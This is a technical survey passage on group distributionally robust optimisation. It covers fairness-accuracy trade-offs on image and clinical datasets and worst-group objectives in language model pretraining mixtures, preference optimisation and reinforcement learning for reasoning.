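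These compromises lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of rules that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) analyses such frontiers for decisions based on each person's probability of success. It finds that their location depends on the population, the decision maker's utilities and the fairness measure, not on the algorithm's technical design, whether that involves changing the data, the training or a finished model's outputs. If a trade-off is forced in this way, a better training objective can only lead to a different point on the frontier.

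*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) calls a distribution group-balanced when the fairest predictor lies between the predictors that are best for each group. Fairness may then require giving up accuracy on one group to gain it on the other. The bird example is group-balanced if the two minority groups count as one. The best rule for the majority follows the background, the best rule for the minority predicts the opposite of what the background suggests, and a rule based on the core feature lies between them.

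The frontier has a corner at the rule that uses the core feature. Optimising a weighted average gives that rule whenever the minority's weight is between 10% and 90%, so a developer would not need the exact weights that group DRO is designed to find. This could be one reason simple upweighting does so well on the image datasets.

### Changing the premises

The conflict in the example depends on a noisy core feature, a fixed set of features and an average taken over the training mixture.

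If the core feature were perfect, following it would give 100% accuracy in every group, so the frontier would shrink to a single point. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) points out that group DRO, minimax regret and the other methods it compares all give the same solution in this case. With two-valued cues, following the core feature is best for both worst-group and average accuracy once it is right more than 95% of the time.

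Real features are usually graded, and with graded features the conflict fades more slowly. Suppose the core feature is a number x, scattered around +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The background a is +1 for water and −1 for land. The rule with the best average answers "waterbird" when

$$\frac{2x}{\sigma^2} + a\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} > 0$$

so the background decides the unclear cases and a strong core feature overrides it. The table compares this rule with one that uses only x, whose accuracy is the same in every group.

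| Accuracy using only the core feature | Best possible average | Worst group under the best-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.0% | 55% |
| 95.5% | 98.5% | 80% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 95% |

The middle row resembles Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues' network for birds on plain grey backgrounds reached 95.5% accuracy in its worst group, while their ordinary ERM model averaged 98.1%, with 74.9% in its worst group. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores class imbalance and how networks train. But it suggests that, given how well these networks can recognise a bird, much of ERM's failure on Waterbirds is necessary to get the best average accuracy.

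Better features improve the achievable trade-off. If the two-valued example had three independent core cues, each right 90% of the time, their majority vote would be right in 97.2% of cases in every group. The best average accuracy would be 98.55%, from a rule that follows the background unless all three cues contradict it. That rule's worst-group accuracy would be 72.9%, compared with zero for the best-average rule in the original example. Using the majority vote to protect the worst group would therefore lower average accuracy by 1.35 points instead of 5.

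Pretraining can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues used ERM to train a vision transformer, a type of image network, on Waterbirds after different kinds of pretraining. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after supervised pretraining on the standard ImageNet collection, 69.9% with a larger version of ImageNet and 82.7% with SWAG, another large collection. They conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining data help, but two networks in their table, both pretrained on large sets of captioned images, reached only about 40%.

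The third premise is the easiest to overlook. If the background agreed with the label in only half of the test photographs, a classifier that followed the background would have an average accuracy of 50%, while one that used the core feature would still have 90%. The core feature gives the better average whenever the background agrees with the label in fewer than 90% of the test photographs.

This explains why two papers appear to disagree about Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues report that average accuracy rises from 84.1% under ERM to 88.8% under group DRO, while Sagawa and colleagues report that it falls. Yang and colleagues take a plain average over the balanced test set, whereas Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. On CelebA, where the test set has roughly the same mix of groups as the training set, both papers find that average accuracy falls.

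### Losses that better training can recover

If one model beats another on both worst-group and average accuracy, the weaker model was not on the frontier, and at least part of its shortfall came from training. On Waterbirds, for example, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining slightly beat the published group DRO figures on both measures. With a strong weight penalty, group DRO also beat ERM on both. Neither comparison shows how far the better model still was from the frontier, which nobody can compute for real photographs.

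Limited data can also cause a trade-off, even when the spurious feature adds no information to the core feature. The spurious feature adds none in the regression that Bombari and Mondelli study, so a model with unlimited data would gain nothing from using it. In the bird example, the background does add information, because its errors are independent of the core feature's.

By their theorem, the weight penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss leaves 𝒞, their measure of reliance on the spurious feature, positive and still rising. The theorem assumes that

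- the inputs are Gaussian, with d core and d spurious inputs;
- the label is a linear function of the core inputs plus noise of variance σ²;
- the core inputs are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance; and
- there are enough examples n for the number of inputs.

With λ_min and λ_max as the smallest and largest variances of the inputs in any direction, the last condition is

$$\frac{2d}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{4}\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{2\lambda_{\max}/\sigma^2}{(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}+1)^2}\right)$$

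The proof follows both quantities as the weight penalty increases from zero. The test loss falls at first because the penalty stops the model from fitting noise. Beyond some strength, it only rises. 𝒞 also increases from zero, and the condition on n ensures that it is still increasing when the test loss has begun its final rise. A penalty slightly weaker than the best one would therefore reduce reliance on the spurious feature but raise the ordinary test loss.

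Shrinking the weights costs the model some of the core feature's signal. The spurious feature is correlated with the core feature, so it can replace part of what is lost. This helps only while the correlation holds. If the label and the model's output both have mean zero and variance one, and new data pair core and spurious features at random, the squared error is at least

$$2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$$

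which is 0.01 for 𝒞 = 0.1 and 0.27 for 𝒞 = 0.5.

The theorem is about a covariance in regression, so it does not quantify the loss in worst-group accuracy. Its condition on n is also demanding. Bombari and Mondelli point out that standard datasets have far more examples than input dimensions, such as 60,000 against about 2,000 for a coloured version of the MNIST digits. But the condition also requires some variation in every direction, which those digits lack because their corner pixels are always the same. The same pattern still appeared in their experiments on coloured digits, so it may hold beyond the conditions of the proof. Unlike the conflict between two noisy cues, this one should shrink as data accumulate, because the best penalty goes to zero.

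### Precision and calibration

Raising worst-group accuracy can worsen measures besides average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, so it does not count false alarms. Yang and colleagues report precision, which does count them, for the class where it is lowest. They also report calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Across the models they trained, worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision tended to move in opposite directions, and they call this a fundamental trade-off. The table compares ERM with group DRO when group labels are available. For each method, they kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the figures show what is possible rather than what a developer would obtain. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

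| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM → group DRO | Worst-class precision, ERM → group DRO | Calibration error, ERM → group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 → 89.0 | 76.4 → 61.5 | 3.3 → 8.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 → 70.6 | 57.8 → 49.6 | 8.1 → 12.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 → 76.0 | 76.0 → 74.7 | 8.1 → 9.8 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 → 85.6 | 90.6 → 90.0 | 6.3 → 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 78.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 | 12.9 → 9.1 |

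The loss of precision is large on CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is much rarer than the other. It is about one point on MultiNLI and MetaShift, whose classes are nearly balanced, and on Waterbirds precision improves by ten points. The loss therefore varies too much between datasets to be called fundamental.

The reported averages on CelebA allow a rough reconstruction of the errors. Group DRO reduces the number of blond people the model misses from about 240 to 110, but increases the number of other people it labels blond from about 740 to 1,600. The error rate on people who aren't blond rises only from about 4% to 9%, but they outnumber blond people in the test set by more than six to one, so this rise adds more errors than the model avoids on blond people. Balanced accuracy barely changes (93.4% and 93.3%). Much of the trade-off arises because the model predicts "blond" more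 often, which is likely to happen with any method that favours a group inside a rare class. In a medical test, the same change would mean fewer missed patients but many more healthy people called back.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. Yang and colleagues describe calibration error as negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy and count this as another trade-off, but a negative correlation would mean that models with higher worst-group accuracy are better calibrated. In their tables, group DRO has the higher calibration error on three of the five datasets above and the lower on two. Their test of stopping rules gives clearer evidence that a well-calibrated model can neglect a group. Averaged over all 12 datasets, stopping when calibration error was lowest left worst-group accuracy 17.9 points below the best possible, compared with 2.4 points for the rule based on worst-class accuracy.

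### Robust objectives on clinical records

A robust objective may also fail to help the worst group. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this on electronic health records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. In their largest dataset, of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, they predicted death in hospital, a stay of a week or longer, and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two intensive-care datasets with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They defined the groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

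They compared ERM on the pooled data with training a separate model for each group, sampling groups equally, selecting models by their worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of these methods beat pooled ERM overall, in the worst group or in any other group. In predicting hospital deaths, group DRO's only improvement was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. When patients were grouped by age, it made predictions worse for several other age groups, especially younger patients. For readmission, no method improved on ERM. The simpler alternatives usually did better than group DRO and needed less tuning.

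It was hard to tell which group was worst. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a loss of 0.04 on the younger group and 0.17 on the older one, because deaths are more common there. Group DRO would then concentrate on the older patients whether or not the model performed poorly for them. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline. Of the five versions of group DRO, this one did the least damage when the groups were ages, and the one that identified the worst group by its AUC did the most.

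Demographic groups in hospital records also differ from the groups in Waterbirds. Age may help to predict death, but it is not a shortcut that gives the wrong answer for everyone in a minority, so the main reason to expect group DRO to help does not apply. The study's networks had plenty of data, and few of the groups were extremely small. Each analysis used one attribute at a time, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge could hide failures in unlabelled or intersectional groups. They also acknowledge that some groups had too few deaths for precise estimates.

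Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers gave it the network size, learning rate and dropout that had worked best for pooled ERM, although they did tune the settings specific to group DRO and when to stop training. On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO needed much stronger regularisation than ERM. The results are good evidence that replacing the objective in an existing clinical pipeline is unlikely to help, but weaker evidence about how a fully tuned group DRO would perform.

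Pfohl and colleagues advise developers who want better predictions for a particular group to collect more data from it, or to take additional measurements that make the outcome less noisy. In the bird example, this corresponds to adding core cues.

### Equal errors, the worst group and the average

When worst-group and average accuracy unavoidably conflict, someone has to decide which group should bear the errors. For example, on two equally large groups, model A might have error rates of 10% and 30%, model B 30% and 30%, and model C 5% and 31%.

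| Criterion (lower is better) | A (10%, 30%) | B (30%, 30%) | C (5%, 31%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 20 | 30 | 18 | C |
| Gap between the groups | 20 | 0 | 26 | B |
| Largest error | 30 | 30 | 31 | A or B |
| Half average, half largest | 25 | 30 | 24.5 | C |

A constraint that requires equal errors selects B, although A is better for one group and no worse for the other. This objection is usually called levelling down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023) raise it against fairness constraints in machine learning. Pfohl and colleagues describe it as a known concern that such constraints often improve the model for no group and can make it worse for all of them, including the group already badly served. The data may allow better predictions for some groups than for others. In Pfohl and colleagues' hospital data, pooled ERM had an AUC of 0.89 for patients aged 30 to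 44 and 0.73 for the oldest. If the lower AUC cannot rise, the only way to equalise the two is to make worse predictions for the younger patients.

*Fairness vs Performance* shows that, for some measures of fairness, the frontier can include rules that accept only people whose probability of success is below a limit. A lender following such a rule would reject the applicants most likely to repay and accept less reliable ones.

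Martinez and colleagues (2020) and Diana and colleagues (2021) advocate minimax fairness, which means minimising the worst group's error instead of equalising errors across groups. For a fixed set of groups, group DRO has the same aim. This objective never rewards raising a better-off group's error, but it doesn't penalise it either if the worst group's error stays the same. An inherently hard group can therefore stop group DRO from improving the others.

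Martinez and colleagues close this gap by also requiring Pareto optimality, which rules out B. According to *FairPOT* (2025), they interpret Pareto optimality as "no unnecessary harm" to any group. Lexicographic order also favours A over B. It compares the largest errors, then the second largest if those are equal, and so on. A and B tie at 30%, so A is preferred because its second-largest error is 10% rather than 30%. But lexicographic order still gives the worst group absolute priority. It prefers A to C because A's worst-group error is one percentage point lower, and it would do so however much C improved the other group.

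A blended objective allows such exchanges. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, warn that a pure worst-group objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They propose

$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g L_g(\theta) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the developer fixes the group weights μ_g and a number χ between 0 and 1. With χ = 0 this is a weighted average, and with χ = 1 it is group DRO. However the worst case shifts during training, group g keeps a weight of at least (1 − χ)μ_g, so no group drops out of the objective. Applied to the error rates of the three models with equal group weights, the blend chooses C when χ is below two thirds and A when it is above.

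A blend does not always produce a compromise. In the example with two-valued cues, the frontier between the two rules is a straight line, so the blend selects one rule or the other. With group weights equal to the training shares, it follows the background when χ is below about 5% and the core feature when χ is above that. A developer who tried χ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would get the same classifier each time and might wrongly conclude that χ has no effect. When the core feature is graded, the frontier curves and intermediate models become possible.

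The case for the plain average is strongest when all errors are equally harmful and group sizes are stable. The background rule makes 50 errors per 1,000 photographs, and a rule based on the core feature makes 100. A person who did not know which group they would belong to would have a 5% chance of an error under the first rule and a 10% chance under the second. Protecting the worst group would add 50 errors per 1,000 photographs, most of them for people who were well served before.

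A modest departure from either condition can reverse the conclusion. If an error in the minority is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as one elsewhere, relying on the core feature causes less total harm. Missing an untreated pneumothorax could easily be that much worse than missing one that already has a drain. If the minority grows from 5% to more than 10% of the data, relying on the core feature produces fewer errors, so it is better even when all errors are equally harmful. The argument from not knowing one's group is also less persuasive when the same people use a system repeatedly, because under the background rule the same people bear all the errors every time.

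## Worst-group objectives in training language models

A language model's average score can hide a weak task, just as a classifier's can hide a weak group. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter language models on several kinds of reasoning problem at once. When every task had equal weight, the models improved quickly at an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown but lagged at logic puzzles and at inferring rules from examples. Giving more weight to the weak tasks raised accuracy on the worst one by 16 to 28 percentage points and kept average accuracy competitive. The groups here are tasks rather than languages, dialects or kinds of user.

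### What changes when the output is text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

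In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of general text, and its loss seldom comes close to zero. A restaurant review, for example, can continue in many ways, and the preceding text doesn't determine which one the writer chose. Perfect fits to the training data, which often made group DRO ineffective on images, are therefore rare in pretraining.

However, inherent difficulty becomes a bigger problem. News is less predictable than restaurant reviews, so a method that compares raw losses will concentrate on news even when the model already predicts it about as well as possible.

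### Topics instead of sentences

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained models on Yelp reviews mixed with news. A model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When reviews made up only 10% of the training text, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, although the data contained just as many different reviews. Part of this rise may reflect less training on reviews. If every model trained on 30,000 batches of 500 sentences, as the paper's settings imply, the second model processed a tenth as many review sentences as the first.

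Their method, topic CVaR, applies CVaR to topics instead of single sentences:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{z} q_z\,\big[L_z(\theta) - H_z\big] \qquad \text{with } q_z \le \frac{p_z}{\alpha}$$

Here p_z is the share of topic z in the training text, L_z is the model's loss on it, and H_z is the lowest loss any model could reach. The difference is the regret that minimax regret uses. The program

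1. sorts the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain,
2. estimates H_z for each topic with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it,
3. ranks the topics by their past loss minus this estimate, and gives each in turn the largest weight allowed until the weights add up to one, and
4. updates the language model using those weights.

With α = 0.2, for example, two topics that each make up 10% of the text could each receive half of the weight, leaving none for the other 80%. Oren and colleagues found training unstable when α was small, so they never set it below 0.2 and gave every topic a minimum weight.

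When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half of the 11-point rise. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, a source absent from the training data. Both changes to ordinary CVaR were necessary. When single sentences replaced topics, perplexity exceeded 80, because garbled sentences could fill the worst fraction of the data. Without the estimates of H_z, training concentrated almost entirely on news.

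The experiments did not include equal sampling of the topics. On the image datasets, equal sampling of groups achieved most of group DRO's gains, so it's hard to tell how much of the 5.5 points required a worst-case objective.

### DoReMi: choosing a mixture with a small model

Pretraining data come from many sources, or domains, such as web pages, books and computer code, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. DoReMi, which Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DoReMi*, uses group DRO to make this decision. It has three steps:

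1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains, and average the domain weights over the whole of training.
3. Use these averages as the proportions of a new mixture, and train a large model on it in the ordinary way.

In the second step, the program compares domains by excess loss, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's:

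$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{i} q_i\,\big[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The reference model's loss serves the same purpose as H_z in topic CVaR, though it only roughly approximates the best possible loss.

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a public collection with 22 domains, using two small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The new mixture raised the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points over The Pile's default mixture. With the new mixture, the model matched the default's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one.

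General web text from one source rose from 11% to 61% of the training mixture, while scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Even so, the large model's loss fell on every domain. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that training on the other domains also improves performance on them.

The next table shows the loss on new text. "Group DRO" refers to the proxy itself, which DoReMi normally discards.

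| Parameters | Training | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains better than default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| | DoReMi mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| | Group DRO | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| 1 billion | Default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| | DoReMi mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| | Group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| 8 billion | Default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
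| | DoReMi mixture (280-million proxy) | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |

At 8 billion parameters, the worst domain and the average improved by almost the same amount, so DoReMi made the model better overall without favouring the worst domain. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with group DRO (the proxy) did worse than the default model on all 22 domains, but the mixture it produced still improved an ordinary model of the same size. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy does worse because its training multiplies losses by the domain weights, whereas the final model trains on more text from the heavily weighted domains. These results support using group DRO to choose a mixture, but count against using it to train the model.

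### Attempts to reproduce and replace DoReMi

The default mixture may have been easy to beat. In a second experiment, on a dataset with eight domains, Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with an equal mixture of the domains. The mixture from the first round performed only as well as the equal one. They then ran DoReMi again, using the first round's mixture to train the reference model, and the new mixture performed as well as one that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

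*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several mixing methods, including DoReMi, with an equal mixture, using models of 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of text sources. No existing method consistently beat the equal mixture on average perplexity, and some results were up to 6.9 points worse. Improving average perplexity was the main practical argument for using DoReMi, although it isn't the quantity DoReMi minimises.

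Chen and colleagues trace the failures to how each method estimates the effect of one source on another. DoReMi's weight update amounts to assuming that training on a source lowers the loss on that source only. But Xie and colleagues explain their gains partly by transfer between domains, which the update does not account for. Chen and colleagues propose Aioli, which estimates these effects during training. It beat the equal mixture on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average.

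*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) tested DoReMi on Dolma, another public collection, with three initial mixtures. A simpler rule called UniMax did better than every version. UniMax spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources while limiting how often any of them repeats, and it doesn't require training small models.

Researchers still use DoReMi as a baseline. *CausalMix* (2026) and *GEM* (2026) both include it alongside RegMix, which trains many small models on different data mixtures and uses their results to predict which mixture will work best. GEM's version of RegMix uses 256 models with a million parameters each. RegMix can optimise directly for whatever score the developer chooses, so it doesn't need a worst-case objective.

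### When groups of people disagree

After pretraining, developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss is

$$\ell = \log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

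where π_θ gives the model's probabilities, π_ref gives those of the model before this training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose 80% of the examples come from people who prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% from people who prefer B. Average loss is lowest at βh = log 4 in favour of A, where the loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Minimising the larger of the two losses instead gives h = 0, where both are 0.69. The relative probabilities of A and B are then the same as before training, so the model has learnt neither group's preference.

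Ramesh and colleagues avoid this stalemate in their 2024 paper by adding the group to the prompt, either as a number or as a description. The model can then favour A for one group and B for the other. Their objective, group robust preference optimisation, is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; D_g)$$

where D_g holds the examples from group g. The weights follow the group DRO update. Unlike the image classifiers, the model needs to know the group when people use it.

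In simulations with two groups, this method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and DPO with each group weighted by the inverse of its size. Its advantage over inverse-size weighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, inverse-size weighting was identical to ordinary DPO, so only the adaptive weights could reduce the worst-group loss further.

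The researchers then used a survey of 2,554 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. They took the answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country, and trained Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as preferred and a randomly chosen other answer as rejected. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target for h, because DPO tends to push probabilities to extremes. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst country than the ordinary version, and smaller differences between countries.

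The second and fifth groups did worst at the start and received the most weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most examples of the five, so weighting groups by inverse size would have reduced its influence.

The design also hides disagreement within each country. An answer chosen by 51% of respondents counts as much as one chosen by 99%, so people with minority views in their own country remain an unlabelled subgroup.

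Ramesh and colleagues also propose the blend of average and worst-group loss discussed in the section on the trade-off with average accuracy. They leave open how to choose its strength χ, and acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

*FairPO* (2025) adapts the objective to classifiers that assign several labels at once. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares five ways to combine conflicting ratings before training begins. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies how much welfare each group can lose because the data record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. This missing information also limits the worst-group objective, since the group with the highest preference loss may not be the one with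 the most at stake.

### Another method called GRPO

Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, but the abbreviation more often means group relative policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning method with no worst-group objective. Its "group" is a set of answers that the model generates for one prompt. A program gives each answer a reward r_j, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and calculates its advantage:

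$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three each have an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this normalisation is a structural weakness when people's preferences differ, and proposes a modified version.

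### Difficulty as the group

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combine group relative policy optimisation with group DRO. They group maths problems by difficulty, which the program works out during training by recording how often at least one of eight answers to each problem is correct (pass@8). It sorts the problems into ten bands on this basis, and problems move between bands as the model improves.

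They tested two methods separately. The first multiplies the advantages in each band by a weight that grows exponentially with the band's average recent loss. The second leaves the weights alone and changes how many answers the model generates per problem, while keeping the average at four. If v_b measures how noisy the training signal is in band b, and q_b is the band's share of the problems, the least noisy allocation is

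$$n_b = \bar{n}\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j\sqrt{v_j}}$$

For two equally common bands with v = 1 and v = 9, this means two answers per problem in the first and six in the second, which reduces the average noise by 20% compared with four in each. The researchers present both methods as forms of group DRO, but this calculation minimises an average over the bands, so it isn't a worst-group objective.

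They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 maths problems. The table shows pass@8 on test problems, in per cent.

| Parameters | Baseline | Reweighted problems | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figures of about 10% are relative improvements. On AIME competition problems, which had the lowest scores, average accuracy rose by only one to three points. The paper reports each run at its best checkpoint, which can inflate the results if the checkpoint was chosen using the test problems.

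These are average scores. In a smaller test on MATH, a collection of competition problems, Panaganti and colleagues also measured accuracy on the worst group, which was 33.9% for the baseline, 37.7% for group DRO with class-based groups and 39.6% for their reweighting method.

It is doubtful that the reweighting method targets the worst band. Panaganti and colleagues base their weights on the loss in group relative policy optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out can be zero both when every answer is correct and when every answer is wrong. The advantages for one prompt always add up to zero, so just after the model has generated its answers, the average loss is zero whatever share of them is correct, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model. Panaganti and colleagues also observe that, early in training, the weights favour problems that the model solves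 more often than the typical problem. Their method may work by emphasising problems that are within reach, which would make it closer to a curriculum than to training for the worst group.

Ramesh and colleagues set the weights by each task's reward instead. When they used reward alone, nearly all the weight went to one task at a time and the others stalled, so they added a measure of how fast each task is improving. They also control the make-up of each batch, because prompts with zero advantages can undo the weighting. Suppose two tasks each supply half of the prompts, but 80% of the harder task's prompts and 20% of the easier task's have zero advantages. The harder task then supplies only a fifth of the remaining prompts. DAPO replaces prompts with zero advantages without controlling the balance between tasks, and their method beat it by 6 points on the worst task.

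### What carries over from image classifiers

Two findings from images recur in text. Defining the worst case over sets of single examples works poorly, as the perplexity above 80 in Oren and colleagues' experiment shows. Simple balancing is hard to improve on, since equal or nearly equal mixtures of sources matched or beat DoReMi in several comparisons. Subtracting a baseline is optional for many image datasets but seems close to essential for text.

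Preference datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so the problem of models fitting their training data perfectly could return in preference training. The five countries supplied about 2,500 examples in total. Because the prompt names the country, a large model could in principle fit every example, and the robust objective might then need strong regularisation or early stopping, as it did on images.

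Gains on Waterbirds are a poor predictor of gains on text. The groups in Waterbirds separate images where a shortcut works from images where it fails, whereas web pages and scientific papers are different kinds of text, and training on one can help with the other.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are probably far larger. In pretraining, group DRO already did worse than ordinary training at 1 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues transferred a data mixture from a proxy model to one about 30 times larger, and they leave open how much further a mixture can transfer. The newer studies also don't report accuracy by language or dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues' 2018 autocomplete experiment, which used two dialects of English, is still closer to measuring this than any of them.
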